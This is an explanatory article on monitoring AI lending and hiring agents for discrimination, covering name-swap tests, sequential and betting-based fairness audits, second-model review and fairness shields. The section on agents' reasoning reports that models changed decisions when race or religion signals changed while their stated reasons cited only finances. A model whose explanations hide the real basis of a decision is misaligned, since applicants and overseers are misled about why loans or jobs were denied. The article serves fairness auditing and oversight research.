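The researchers then collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and compared the spread across six names with the spread that six runs would produce by chance. The spread across names was larger than this noise in 10 of the 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, down from 32. In most of those ten, the model's decisions barely varied between runs, so there was almost no noise to compare with.

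Morla and colleagues also tested whether the same groups consistently scored lower by shuffling the group labels within each case and counting how often chance produced an equally consistent order. Four of 34 combinations passed this test after correction for multiple testing, all of them in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of the four, the model advanced 50 percent of candidates with white men's names and 65 percent of those with Black women's names, which fails the four-fifths rule. The researchers say a replication would be more likely to overturn the direction of the effect than any of their other results.

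Names had no significant effect in lending, but this is weak evidence of fairness. The test used only 12 loan profiles, and the main model approved 94 percent of the borderline ones, leaving little room for a difference between names. Llama approved 56 percent of them and still showed no effect, but the design would probably not have detected a moderate one. The benchmark also tests less of an agent's behavior than its name suggests, because the model makes each decision in a single call and never uses a tool.

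### Pairs from many applicants

A lender that mainly wants to know whether names affect the agent can run every application once under each of two names and combine the pairs. This is a better use of the budget than rerunning one file thousands of times. If the agent favors one name in 10 percent of pairs and the other in 5 percent, detecting the net difference of 5 points takes about 470 pairs, which a lender with 100 applications a day would have in five days. The earlier test of real approval rates needed two months to find a gap of that size when the smaller group made up 10 percent of applicants.

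This test doesn't require anyone to know or guess an applicant's race, and it can use the same set of test names for every applicant. But it measures only how the agent responds to names, and it can't show which applicants were unfairly denied.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used pairs in this way to test seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model propose factors that might affect the decisions, then tested each on up to 2,500 cases. Most of the effects they found were between 2 and 6 percentage points. In loan decisions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often. An effect of this size would be nearly impossible to detect by rerunning one file.

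Every gender effect they reported favored women, and every racial or ethnic effect favored minority applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found that models favored women and Black candidates, but penalized disabled candidates. The human employers in the résumé experiments mostly disfavored minority applicants. A monitor that checks only for harm to minorities would miss much of the models' bias, and a man who is denied a loan because of his sex also has a disparate-treatment claim.

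### Tests in realistic conditions

A model that passes a laboratory test may still discriminate in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated earlier hiring tests in which a simple instruction not to discriminate had worked. At first, four open models showed gaps of under about 2 points between groups. The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, one model's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate.

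Small changes had effects that were hard to predict. Commercial models that answered only yes or no showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in the Meta version. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought the gaps back. The largest differences in interview rates across the main settings were about 12 percentage points.

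AgentFairBench used stripped-down profiles, so its small effects may understate those in real use. A live check avoids this problem because it runs the lender's own instructions on a real file. It would also detect bias caused by a new sentence in those instructions, which an earlier laboratory test couldn't do.

### What changing a name misses

A name is only one of many signals of race or social background in a file. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added one line about an alumni group. Models favored candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in other ways, but suppressing the models' internal signals for race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the reason. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies other social and cultural markers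 that remain in anonymized résumés.

If the monitor changes only the name on a copy of a Morehouse graduate's application, the agent can still infer from the college that he is probably Black. The original and the copy may get the same answer because the agent is fair or because it inferred his race both times. Zip codes cause the same problem in loan files.

The monitor could change the college too, but then someone has to decide which attributes to treat as effects of race and which as merit. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) defines discrimination as a different outcome after a change in the protected characteristic and anything that logically depends on it. In one of its examples, a hiring program, ethnicity affects the rank of a candidate's college, so the altered copy may have a better college as well as a different name. An employer could object that it is allowed to prefer better colleges,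 and the lender in the car-loan case could say the same about steady income.

Changing more of the file also makes the person it describes less realistic. For example, one altered loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' study had the name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation. The study's quality check rejected 42 percent of the proposed factors, often because changing one also changed something else.

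The agent's earlier steps are harder to test. Suppose it asked an applicant named Miller to explain a gap in his income, but never asked the woman. If the monitor copies her file at the moment of decision and changes the name on one copy, both copies lack an explanation and both end in denial. To find the difference, the monitor has to restart the agent from the beginning under another name. The agent may then ask a question she was never asked, and the monitor would have to invent a reply or stop. Stopping may be enough, because a question the agent asks only under one name is a reason to put the denial on hold.

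This method cannot detect disparate impact. A neutral rule, such as the $400,000 minimum, gives the same answer whatever the name, so the agent would pass no matter how many copies the monitor ran.

### Comparing each new applicant with earlier ones

Instead of inventing a second applicant, a monitor can look for a real one. To check individual fairness, it searches the log for someone similar who got a different decision. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont that does this after every decision. In the simplest case, it returns this set of earlier decisions:

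{i : d(x, xᵢ) ≤ ε and z ≠ zᵢ}

Here x is the new application and z is its outcome, while xᵢ and zᵢ are an earlier application and its outcome. The function d measures how different two applications are, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as similar. If the set is empty, there is no alarm. Otherwise, a reviewer gets the conflicting files. For the woman with the car loan, the set might include the man with equally irregular deposits whose loan the agent approved last week.

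The difficulty was speed, because the log grows with every decision. The simplest monitor compares each new case with every stored one. Others sort the stored cases into regions so that the search can skip distant ones, and rebuild this index only occasionally. On three standard datasets about people, with between 1,000 and 48,800 cases, the search took at most about 5 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary laptop. The researchers also ran the monitors on a log of 10.5 million decisions.

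The search is exact, so it finds every conflicting case within the chosen distance (ε) and no others. Whether those cases are unfair depends on the distance. In the tests on data about people, between zero and 55 percent of decisions conflicted with an earlier one, depending on the model and the dataset. A lender can't send half its files to loan officers, so it might set a smaller distance, but then it would miss applicants who differ slightly more. Some conflicts are also unavoidable if the agent uses a cutoff, because similar applicants can fall on either side of it.

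An alarm doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong or why they differed. The agent may have been too generous to the man, or an update may have changed its standards between the two applications. The monitor can narrow down the cause by running both files again under both names. If the man's file fails half the time under his own name, the agent is probably inconsistent. If it fails mostly under the woman's name, the name probably affects the decision.

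This kind of monitor has limits too. If the agent denies every seasonal worker, the monitor will have no approved one to compare with the woman. It also needs applications in a form it can measure. Income and debt are already numbers, but someone has to decide how to compare two explanations for a missed payment.

### Can the agent's own reasoning reveal bias?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they decide, and reading it would be much less work than rerunning the case. An openly discriminatory reason would be strong evidence of discrimination, but not finding one is weak evidence that the decision was fair. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender as a factor in any of these cases. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening a résumé takes so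 little step-by-step thought that a model can easily write a plausible justification for either answer.

In a lending example from Arcuschin and colleagues, two versions of an application had the same finances but a different sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 denied one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all the pairs in which this change flipped the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of responses. The woman's "unstable income" could be an explanation of this kind, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether income was the real reason.

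Mentioning a characteristic doesn't prove that it affected the decision either. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses sometimes counted demographics in an applicant's favor in admissions cases, but described them as irrelevant in loan cases. A monitor that searched for such words would flag Grok far more often, whether or not race had affected its decisions.

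More reasoning doesn't reliably make an agent's decisions fairer. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that reasoning removed some differences between paired cases but created others that were about five times as large per pair. According to the paper, the appearance of deliberation shouldn't be taken as assurance that a decision is fair.

Records of an agent's intermediate steps may contain more evidence than its final explanation. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, set up hiring committees of AI agents with roles such as recruiter and technical lead. They changed names, universities, hobbies or career gaps in real résumés and collected 311,494 records of how the committees handled the résumés. Hiring rates could look balanced even when the agents treated candidates differently along the way. For example, career gaps led agents to write more suspicious notes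 and ask for more skeptical investigation, but had no large effect on who got the job.

The agents wrote these notes in fields called "private assessments" because the researchers asked them to, so the notes don't reveal the agents' hidden reasoning. Nobody carried out the investigations the agents requested, and a program scored the notes partly by searching for particular words. New instructions reduced the study's overall measure of unfair treatment by 72.3 percent, but some of that drop may reflect more careful wording. A log of the questions an agent actually asked and the documents it demanded would give a live monitor firmer evidence, though the monitor would still need a similar case for comparison.

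### Review by a second model

A lender could have another model review each decision before the applicant sees it, instead of searching for words. Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027) tested such a system on chatbot answers in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*. One model writes an answer, a second checks it against 15 ethical guidelines, and a third rewrites it until it passes. The second model is given only the answer and the guidelines, so that the original request can't influence its judgment.

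The results depended heavily on which model did which job. On the same 262 prompts, the system flagged 221 violations when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, judged and rewrote the answers, and 1,763 when Claude wrote them and GPT-4o mini judged and rewrote them. One answer went through 144 rounds before it passed. Every answer eventually passed, but the judge model's verdicts determined both what counted as a violation and whether it had been fixed. The study had no independent record of which answers were unfair.

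Hiding the request from the judge makes some sense for offensive or stereotyped language, which is visible in the answer, but it is a poor design for loan decisions. A letter that denies the woman's loan because of unstable income breaks none of the guidelines, and a judge given only the letter can't detect that the agent approved a man with the same deposits.

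## What can a running monitor of group rates guarantee?

Tests of single decisions miss neutral rules such as the $400,000 minimum, so a live monitor also has to track each group's approval rate. Updating those rates as decisions come in is easy, but deciding when a gap between them justifies an alarm is harder. The usual significance tests assume a single check after a planned number of decisions, while a live monitor checks after every decision.

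### The cost of looking often

Suppose an agent treats men and women alike, and the lender tests for a gap at the 5 percent level every month. If each test uses only the latest month's decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, as it is for separate tests on several kinds of loan. If each test uses all the decisions so far, the tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly:

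| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, new decisions only | Chance of a false alarm, all decisions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 19 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent | 32 percent |

Either way, a lender that keeps testing will eventually accuse a fair agent. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) proved this for a monitor that reports a running average with a margin of error. If the margin is valid only for a single check, the true value will almost surely fall outside it at some point in an endless run. But their proof relies on what happens after about 10¹⁷ decisions, so the table is a better guide for a lender.

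The remedy is an anytime-valid test, which a lender can check after every decision without raising the overall false-alarm rate. Researchers have built such tests in two main ways.

### Margins of error that hold at every look

Computer scientists use the term runtime verification for checking a system by watching it run, without needing to see its code. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky brought this idea to fairness in *Fairness-Aware Programming* (2019), with a framework for monitoring fairness requirements while a program makes decisions. Henzinger and several co-authors have developed it since. For approval rates, a monitor of this kind works as follows:

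1. After each decision, it adds one to the count for the applicant's group and, if the agent approved the loan, one to that group's approvals.
2. It divides approvals by decisions to get each group's rate.
3. It calculates a margin of error for each rate.
4. It subtracts one rate from the other and adds the two margins together.
5. It raises an alarm if the resulting range for the gap excludes zero.

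Only the third step differs from an ordinary test. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give both versions of the margin, where t is the number of decisions about the group and δ is the accepted risk of error:

margin for one look = √[ln(2/δ) / (2t)]

margin for all looks = √[1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / t]

The second margin is wider because the δ has to cover every look, including future ones. With a total risk of 5 percent, split equally between two groups, the margins for the gap are:

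| Decisions per group | One look | All looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 points | 59 points |
| 1,000 | 9 points | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 6 points |

If a lender monitors the gap in approval rates with an interval that stays valid at every look, it would need about 4,000 decisions per group before the interval around an observed gap of 10 points excluded zero. A single planned test needs about 290 per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. If women make up 10 percent of applicants and the lender makes 100 decisions a day, the monitor would take about six months and the single test 18 days. Part of the difference comes from the monitor's formula, which allows for an approval rate of 50 percent, where decisions vary most, even when the real rates are near 80 percent.

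In experiments with simulated lending and college admissions, Henzinger and colleagues' monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each observation, so computing time is not an obstacle to live monitoring.

The guarantee depends mainly on the agent's chance of approving each group staying the same and on the monitor having each applicant's correct group. If the lender guesses race with BISG, the margin doesn't cover errors in the guesses.

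### When the monitor sees only part of the process

The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* also work for Markov chains, a more general kind of process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. In a lending example, the state includes an applicant's group and credit score, and the next event is an approval or a denial. If the monitor can observe the whole state, it can estimate the probability of each next event with few further assumptions.

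A monitor outside the lender may have access to the group and the decision but not the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers this case, and the 2025 paper extended the method to margins that hold at every check. The method assumes that the process has settled into a stable long-run pattern. It also needs an upper limit on the "mixing time", roughly how long the starting point continues to affect the process.

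For a quantity that depends on one observation at a time, this makes the one-look margin 3√τ times as wide as for a fixed process, where τ is the limit on the mixing time. The monitor therefore needs 9τ times as many decisions to reach the same margin, or 90 times as many if τ is 10. A lender has no obvious way to find out what τ is for its own applicants and agent.

A monitor that assumes a fixed process can report wrong results with high confidence. Suppose a lending agent favors men for months at a time, then women for equally long, so that the two balance out over many years. After the first few months, the monitor would report a large permanent gap. This would misstate the long-run average, though it would correctly describe how the agent was treating women at the time, which is what women applying for loans would care about.

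Cano and colleagues separate the questions a monitor might answer. It can report the actual approval rates so far just by counting. To estimate the agent's current chance of approving someone from each group, it needs assumptions about how that chance changes. Without assumptions, no monitor can make a reliable statement about the long run, because an agent could behave the same way for any number of decisions and then change completely.

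### Following a system that changes

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) considers lending policies that change the population they apply to. A bank might give eligible people in two groups the same chance of a loan, but if more borrowers in the poorer group default, that group's credit scores fall and the gap between the groups widens.

Their monitor tracks the current gap in average scores between groups. It uses a rule for how much each event changes a group's average. For example, if a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points and the group has 1,000 members, each default lowers the group's average by 0.05 points, and 200 defaults lower it by 10. The monitor removes these accumulated changes from each score it observes, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and then adds the changes back to get the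 current average.

This works only if someone knows the rule. Credit scores may follow one approximately, but there is no formula for how a new version of a language model will change women's approval rates. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that the borrower repays or defaults in the same step as the bank's decision, although a car loan takes years to repay. Its margins are valid for each check on its own, so a lender that relied on them for repeated alarms would again face the problem in the first table.

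### Testing by betting

The second approach needs far fewer decisions. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that the agent is unfair. For each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, she decides in advance what share of her money to bet on the man doing better. After t pairs she has:

stake = (1 + λ₁(m₁ − w₁)) × (1 + λ₂(m₂ − w₂)) × … × (1 + λₜ(mₜ − wₜ))

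Here m is 1 if the agent approved the man and 0 if it didn't, w is the same for the woman, and λ is the share of the stake that the bettor risks. If both get the same answer, the stake doesn't change. If only the man gets a loan, the stake grows by the share λ, and if only the woman does, it shrinks by the same share. A negative λ is a bet that the woman will do better.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches $20. If the agent is fair, each bet is fair too, so the skeptic can't expect to make money whatever λ she chooses. Suppose 1,000 skeptics start with $1 each, and each bets against a fair lender, stopping if she reaches $20. Their expected total never exceeds $1,000, so on average at most 50 of them reach $20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5 percent, no matter how often anyone checks. In general, raising the alarm at 1/α times the starting stake keeps the rate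 at or below α.

Now suppose the agent approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women. Only the man gets a loan in 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent, of pairs, and only the woman does in 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. The stake's average growth per pair, on a logarithmic scale, is:

0.24 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.14 × ln(1 − λ)

The best share to bet is λ = (0.24 − 0.14) / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 26 percent. The log of the stake then grows by an average of 0.0133 per pair. Since ln(20) is 3.00, the stake typically reaches $20 after 3.00 / 0.0133, or about 225 pairs.

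A single planned test with 290 decisions per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, while a betting monitor has only about a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm by the 225th pair, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The monitor needs about 330 pairs to reach 80 percent. The skeptic in this example also knows in advance that women do worse, and a planned test for a gap in that direction alone would need about 230 decisions per group. Checking after every decision therefore requires roughly 40 percent more decisions, even with the ideal bet.

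In practice nobody knows the ideal bet. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts by betting nothing and adjusts λ after each pair, never risking more than half the stake. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee intact but slows detection. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of the slowdown, since for a 10-point gap it shows only that the average wait is below about 103,000 pairs.

### Adapting the bet to a real lender

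Applicants don't arrive in pairs, so the monitor waits until it has decisions about both groups before comparing them. If nine men apply for every woman, for example, it compares each woman's result with the average for the men who applied since the last comparison. With more than two groups, the monitor runs several bets at once and raises the alarm threshold for each. Five groups require four bets, and the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 80 times its starting stake.

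A lender may also want to ignore small gaps. The monitor can subtract a tolerance from each result and run one bet in each direction, with an alarm at 40 times the starting stake. Detection takes much longer when the real gap is close to the tolerance. With approval rates of 80 and 70 percent and a tolerance of 5 points, the typical wait rises from 225 pairs to about 1,100.

Chugg and colleagues add a final step for audits that end without an alarm. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 20, and declares the system unfair if the skeptic's stake is at least as large as the result. If the skeptic ended with $8, the lender would have a 40 percent chance of failing. This step keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and catches more unfair systems, but a regulator would have trouble defending a finding that depended on a random draw.

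### What happened in the experiments

Chugg and colleagues tested their method on data about credit defaults, public health insurance coverage and medical insurance costs, with gaps of about 3, 9 and 6 percentage points. They compared it with two ways of repeating an ordinary test after each new batch of decisions. One used the same significance level every time. The other halved the level with each batch, which limits the total risk of a false alarm but soon makes the test very strict. If the overall level is 5 percent, the tenth batch is tested at 0.005 percent.

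The betting test usually raised the alarm soonest for a given false-alarm rate. The unadjusted test was faster in a few cases, but in those cases it also flagged a fair model as unfair about half the time or more. The adjusted test was slower than the betting test because it was so conservative.

They then used a fair model for the first 400 steps and replaced it with an unfair one. Every method took longer to react, and betting still did best. The adjusted test sometimes exceeded its guaranteed false-alarm rate, because the ordinary test it is based on assumes that the pattern of decisions doesn't change over time.

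*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an outside auditor who can send a model at most 4,000 cases. The auditor tests whether the gap between men and women exceeds 5 percentage points, and can stop early with a finding of violation or compliance. If neither is clear by the limit, the result is inconclusive.

The researchers used models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a model with a true gap of 17.2 points in positive predictions, the auditor needed an average of 191 cases. For another with a gap of 9.2 points, the average was 2,349, and a quarter of the audits were still inconclusive. When the auditor could see the models' raw internal scores, these averages fell to 77 and 708. But an audit of raw scores tests a different gap against a different limit, so part of the reduction may come from where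 the researchers set that limit.

Equal opportunity, which compares only people who actually earn more than $50,000, was much harder to audit. Audits reached no conclusion 80 percent of the time for a model with a true gap of 7.5 points, and 70 percent of the time for one with a gap of 8.2 points. A test that waited for all the available cases was always right about these two models, but it had to be, because it used the same cases that the researchers had used to define the right answer.

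The auditor never cleared a model that exceeded the limit, though it wrongly flagged one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test and don't claim an exact false-alarm rate. A regulator who wanted to impose penalties based on such audits would need thresholds with a firmer guarantee on false alarms.

### FairMon and a month of Google Play decisions

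Most of this research has tested monitors on simulations and standard datasets. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, built a tool that someone who isn't an expert in monitoring could run on real decisions. The user writes a fairness requirement in one or a few lines, such as:

raise an alarm if |P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 2)| > ε

FairMon then calculates the rates from incoming data, over the whole history or a recent window, and plots them with a red bar wherever the gap exceeds the limit ε. The new notation shortened one requirement for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants from 30 lines to 13.

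Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a public European Union database in which large online platforms report their content moderation decisions and the reasons for them. They measured the share of Google Play Store decisions in December 2025 that were made by software rather than a person, for each content language. The share stayed above 90 percent for Italian and English. For German it often fell below 80 percent but came close to 100 percent on weekends.

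The weekend pattern recurs too regularly to be chance, and the simplest explanation is that German-speaking moderators mostly work on weekdays. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that moderation may differ in quality between languages. The data can't show this, because a platform can automate more decisions in one language without making worse ones. The data do show that an outsider can follow a platform's conduct day by day when the law requires it to publish its decisions, but no comparable public record exists for car loans.

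FairMon's alarms have no statistical guarantee of the kind described above. As the paper describes it, the tool compares an estimated rate or gap with a limit the user chooses, without calculating a margin of error. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of men and 80 percent of women, receives applications from 90 men and 10 women a day, and sets the limit at a gap of 10 percentage points. A monitor using one day's decisions would raise a false alarm on about 45 percent of days. A monitor using a week's decisions would raise one in about 5 percent of weeks, which gives a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

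FairMon can also pull a rate toward an expected value when there is little data, which reduces false alarms. The weight given to the expected value is called "confidence", which a user could easily mistake for the probability that an alarm is correct. Combining FairMon's notation and display with an anytime-valid test would probably be better for a lender than using either alone.

### Short and long windows

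A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to change. If an agent treats men and women alike for 10,000 decisions and then develops a 10-point gap, the overall gap after another 1,000 decisions is only about 0.9 points. A window that drops old decisions reacts sooner, but its estimates have more chance error because they use fewer decisions.

The table shows this for the same lender, with 90 men and 10 women a day and an initial approval rate of 80 percent for both. An update then lowers the rate for women. The second column gives the range within which 95 percent of gaps would fall by chance. The other columns show how long the expected gap in the window takes to leave that range. At that point, the monitor has about an even chance of detecting the drop.

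| Window | Chance range | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | ±9.9 points | 7 days | Never | Never |
| 30 days | ±4.8 points | 14 days | 29 days | Never |
| 90 days | ±2.8 points | 25 days | 50 days | Never |
| 365 days | ±1.4 points | 50 days | 100 days | 250 days |

"Never" means that the gap stays within the range even when every decision in the window was made after the update. So the best window depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows beforehand. A lender could run all four windows at once, but it would have to widen the ranges to allow for the extra tests.

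The betting test has no window, but it has a similar weakness. Chugg and colleagues showed that it will eventually detect a gap that appears after a fair period and stays above some minimum size. But if the fair period was very long, their proof allows detection to take just as long. If the gap later closes, the test may never detect it.

The lender could start a new bet whenever it updates the agent, so that old decisions don't slow the monitor down. Each new bet has its own 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With monthly updates, a lender whose agent was always fair could have up to a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, it would have to set the alarm at 240 times the starting stake instead of 20. In the earlier example, this raises the typical wait from 225 pairs to about 410.

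### Has the agent changed, or have the applicants?

A gap in approval rates can appear even when the agent stays the same. Suppose it approves 90 percent of applicants with strong credit and 50 percent of those with weak credit, whatever their sex. In January, three-quarters of both male and female applicants have strong credit, so the approval rate is 80 percent for each group. In February, the lender signs up new dealers, and now only half of the female applicants have strong credit, so their approval rate drops to 70 percent.

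All the approval-rate monitors described above would respond to this as they would to a change in the agent. The betting test, for example, counts a gap as unfair whether it comes from the model or the population. That may suit a lender in Illinois, given the state's new disparate-impact law. But an engineer who responded to the alarm by looking for a fault in the latest update would not find one.

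A fairly easy way to distinguish a change in how the system decides from a change in who is applying is to track approval rates separately for applicants with strong and weak credit. In this example those rates don't move, so the change must be in who is applying. Like any control for credit factors, this method requires data on more decisions and depends on choosing the right factors.

The lender can also keep a fixed set of old applications and run them through every new version of the agent before it makes any real decisions. If women's approval rate on this set drops, the change comes from the agent, because the applications are the same. A few hundred applications are enough to detect a large change. But old applications won't show how the agent handles kinds of applicants who have only recently begun to apply.

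### An annual audit of an agent that changes every month

An annual audit faces the same problem on a larger scale. An auditor who tests the version in use on the day of the audit learns little about the versions that replace it over the next 12 months, while one who tests all of the year's decisions together may miss a bad version among the good ones.

Suppose the lender updates its agent every month, and the version it uses in March approves women 10 percentage points less often than men. The other 11 versions are fair. About 300 women apply in March, and roughly 30 fewer get loans than would at the men's rate. Over the year the gap is 0.8 points, and a test at the 5 percent level has about a 22 percent chance of detecting it.

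A monitor that tested each month separately would do much better. Even if it divided the 5 percent risk of a false alarm equally among 12 monthly tests, it would have about an 86 percent chance of detecting the gap at the end of March. An annual auditor who knew the dates of the updates could run the same 12 tests with the same chance of finding the gap, but the women denied loans in March would have to wait until the audit before anyone noticed.

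## Can a system correct disparities while it runs?

A monitor that tested each month's decisions would probably catch the faulty March version of the lending agent, but only after about 30 women had lost loans. To help those women in time, software would have to change decisions before the applicants heard about them. Cano and colleagues distinguish a monitor, which only estimates how fair a system is, from an enforcer, or shield, which can also overwrite the system's outcomes.

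Keeping an approval rate near a target is easy if nothing else matters. A simple enforcer can do it without reading any applications, by approving the next applicant whenever the rate so far is at or below the target and denying otherwise. A useful shield also changes as few of the agent's decisions as it can.

### How a fairness shield decides

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a program, called a shield, that sits between a decision-making system and the people it judges. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the system's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it, then makes the final decision. After a fixed number of decisions, the gap between groups must be within a set limit, whoever applies. The shield is designed to meet this requirement with the lowest expected total penalty.

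It plans by working backward. Let v be the expected cost of all the overrides still to come. After the last decision, v is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that:

v(h) = Σₓ P(x) × min{v(h, accept x), v(h, override x) + c}

Here h is the record so far, x is a possible next case, P(x) is its probability and c is the cost of overriding it. The infinite cost rules out any choice that might make the limit impossible to meet. For approval rates, the shield needs only four counts from the record: the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group. For 100 decisions there are fewer than 5 million combinations of these counts, and computing the whole plan took about a second.

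Suppose a shield handles four loan applicants and must end with a gap of at most 50 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates. Each applicant is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the agent approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women, and every override carries a penalty of 1.

| Applicant | Agent recommends | Shield decides | Approved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man | Approve | Approve | 1 of 1 men |
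| 2. Woman | Deny | Deny | 1 of 1 men, 0 of 1 women |
| 3. Woman | Deny | Approve | 1 of 1 men, 1 of 2 women |
| 4. Man | Approve | Approve | 2 of 2 men, 1 of 2 women |

When the first woman applies, overriding her denial would use one override and leave an expected 0.03 for later, or 1.03 in total. Accepting the denial leaves an expected 0.83, so the shield accepts it. It can't accept the second woman's denial, because if the last applicant were also a woman, approving her would raise the approval rate for women only to 1 in 3, against 1 in 1 for men, a gap of 67 points.

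The second woman therefore got a loan because of her place in the queue, and her file may have been weaker than the first woman's. If the third applicant had been a man, the shield would have had to deny him no matter how strong his file was, in case the fourth applicant was also a man.

Cano and colleagues suggest penalizing overrides of high-confidence recommendations more heavily, so that most overrides would fall on borderline cases. In their experiments, though, they penalized every override equally.

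### What the shield guarantees

The experiments used standard datasets on incomes, criminal defendants, German borrowers and a bank's marketing calls. Runs of 100 decisions broke the limit on approval rates in 44 percent of cases without a shield and in none with one. When the limit was 10 points, the shield typically lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and never by as much as 9.

Enforcing equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people, reduced accuracy far more. Enforcing it between men and women in the German credit data lowered accuracy by 52 to 54 points, enough to make even a perfect model wrong more often than right. This is probably because the shield has no data on who is qualified when it decides, so it has to guard against every possibility. It also needs that data after each decision, and a lender can't get it for the applicants it denied.

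The shield's guarantee covers the approval rates in the log, so the shield can work with far fewer decisions than a statistical test needs. But it also corrects gaps due to chance, which are common when one group is small, so it will sometimes override a fair agent's decisions.

Henzinger and colleagues list as a limitation that shields need precise probabilities for each kind of applicant and recommendation. According to *Fairness Shields*, wrong probabilities make the overrides more disruptive than necessary but leave the guarantee intact. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that the guarantee holds only if the shield covers every kind of case that can occur. The shield also needs each applicant's group as an input. If a lender guesses race from names and addresses, the shield will equalize approval rates between the guessed groups.

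Decisions can be fair in each period and still unfair overall. Suppose 10 men and 90 women apply to a lender in January and it denies everyone, then 90 men and 10 women apply in February and it approves everyone. The gap in approval rates is zero in both months, but over the two months the lender has approved 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women. In tests over ten periods of 50 decisions, a shield that started afresh each period kept the overall gap within the limit in 96 percent of runs. A shield that took earlier periods into account did so in every run, but it had to recompute its plan each period.

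Another shield design keeps each group's approval rate within a fixed band, but it works only if enough people from each group apply. A 10-point band requires at least 10 applicants from each group per period. If women make up 10 percent of applicants and each period covers 50 decisions, only about one period in 40 will include at least 10 women, and the shield will do nothing in the others.

Checking only at the end of a period also allows large gaps between groups in the middle. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) tests newer shields with two limits, one on the running gap (15 points in its experiments) and a tighter one on the long-run gap (7.5 points). All this work has so far been tested only on simulations and standard datasets. The enforcement methods that Cano and colleagues survey also assume a stable process whose behavior is known in advance.

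### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The main system of this kind in real use decides who sees ads. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads that October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

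An ad's eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria and have recently seen ads on Meta. The system compares this audience with the people who actually see the ad:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of showings|

This "variance" is the smallest share of showings that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match. The calculation weights eligible users by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. Suppose the eligible audience is 15 percent Black, 20 percent Hispanic, 55 percent white and 10 percent other, and those groups receive 8, 15, 67 and 10 percent of the showings. The variance is half of 7 + 5 + 12 + 0, or 12 percent.

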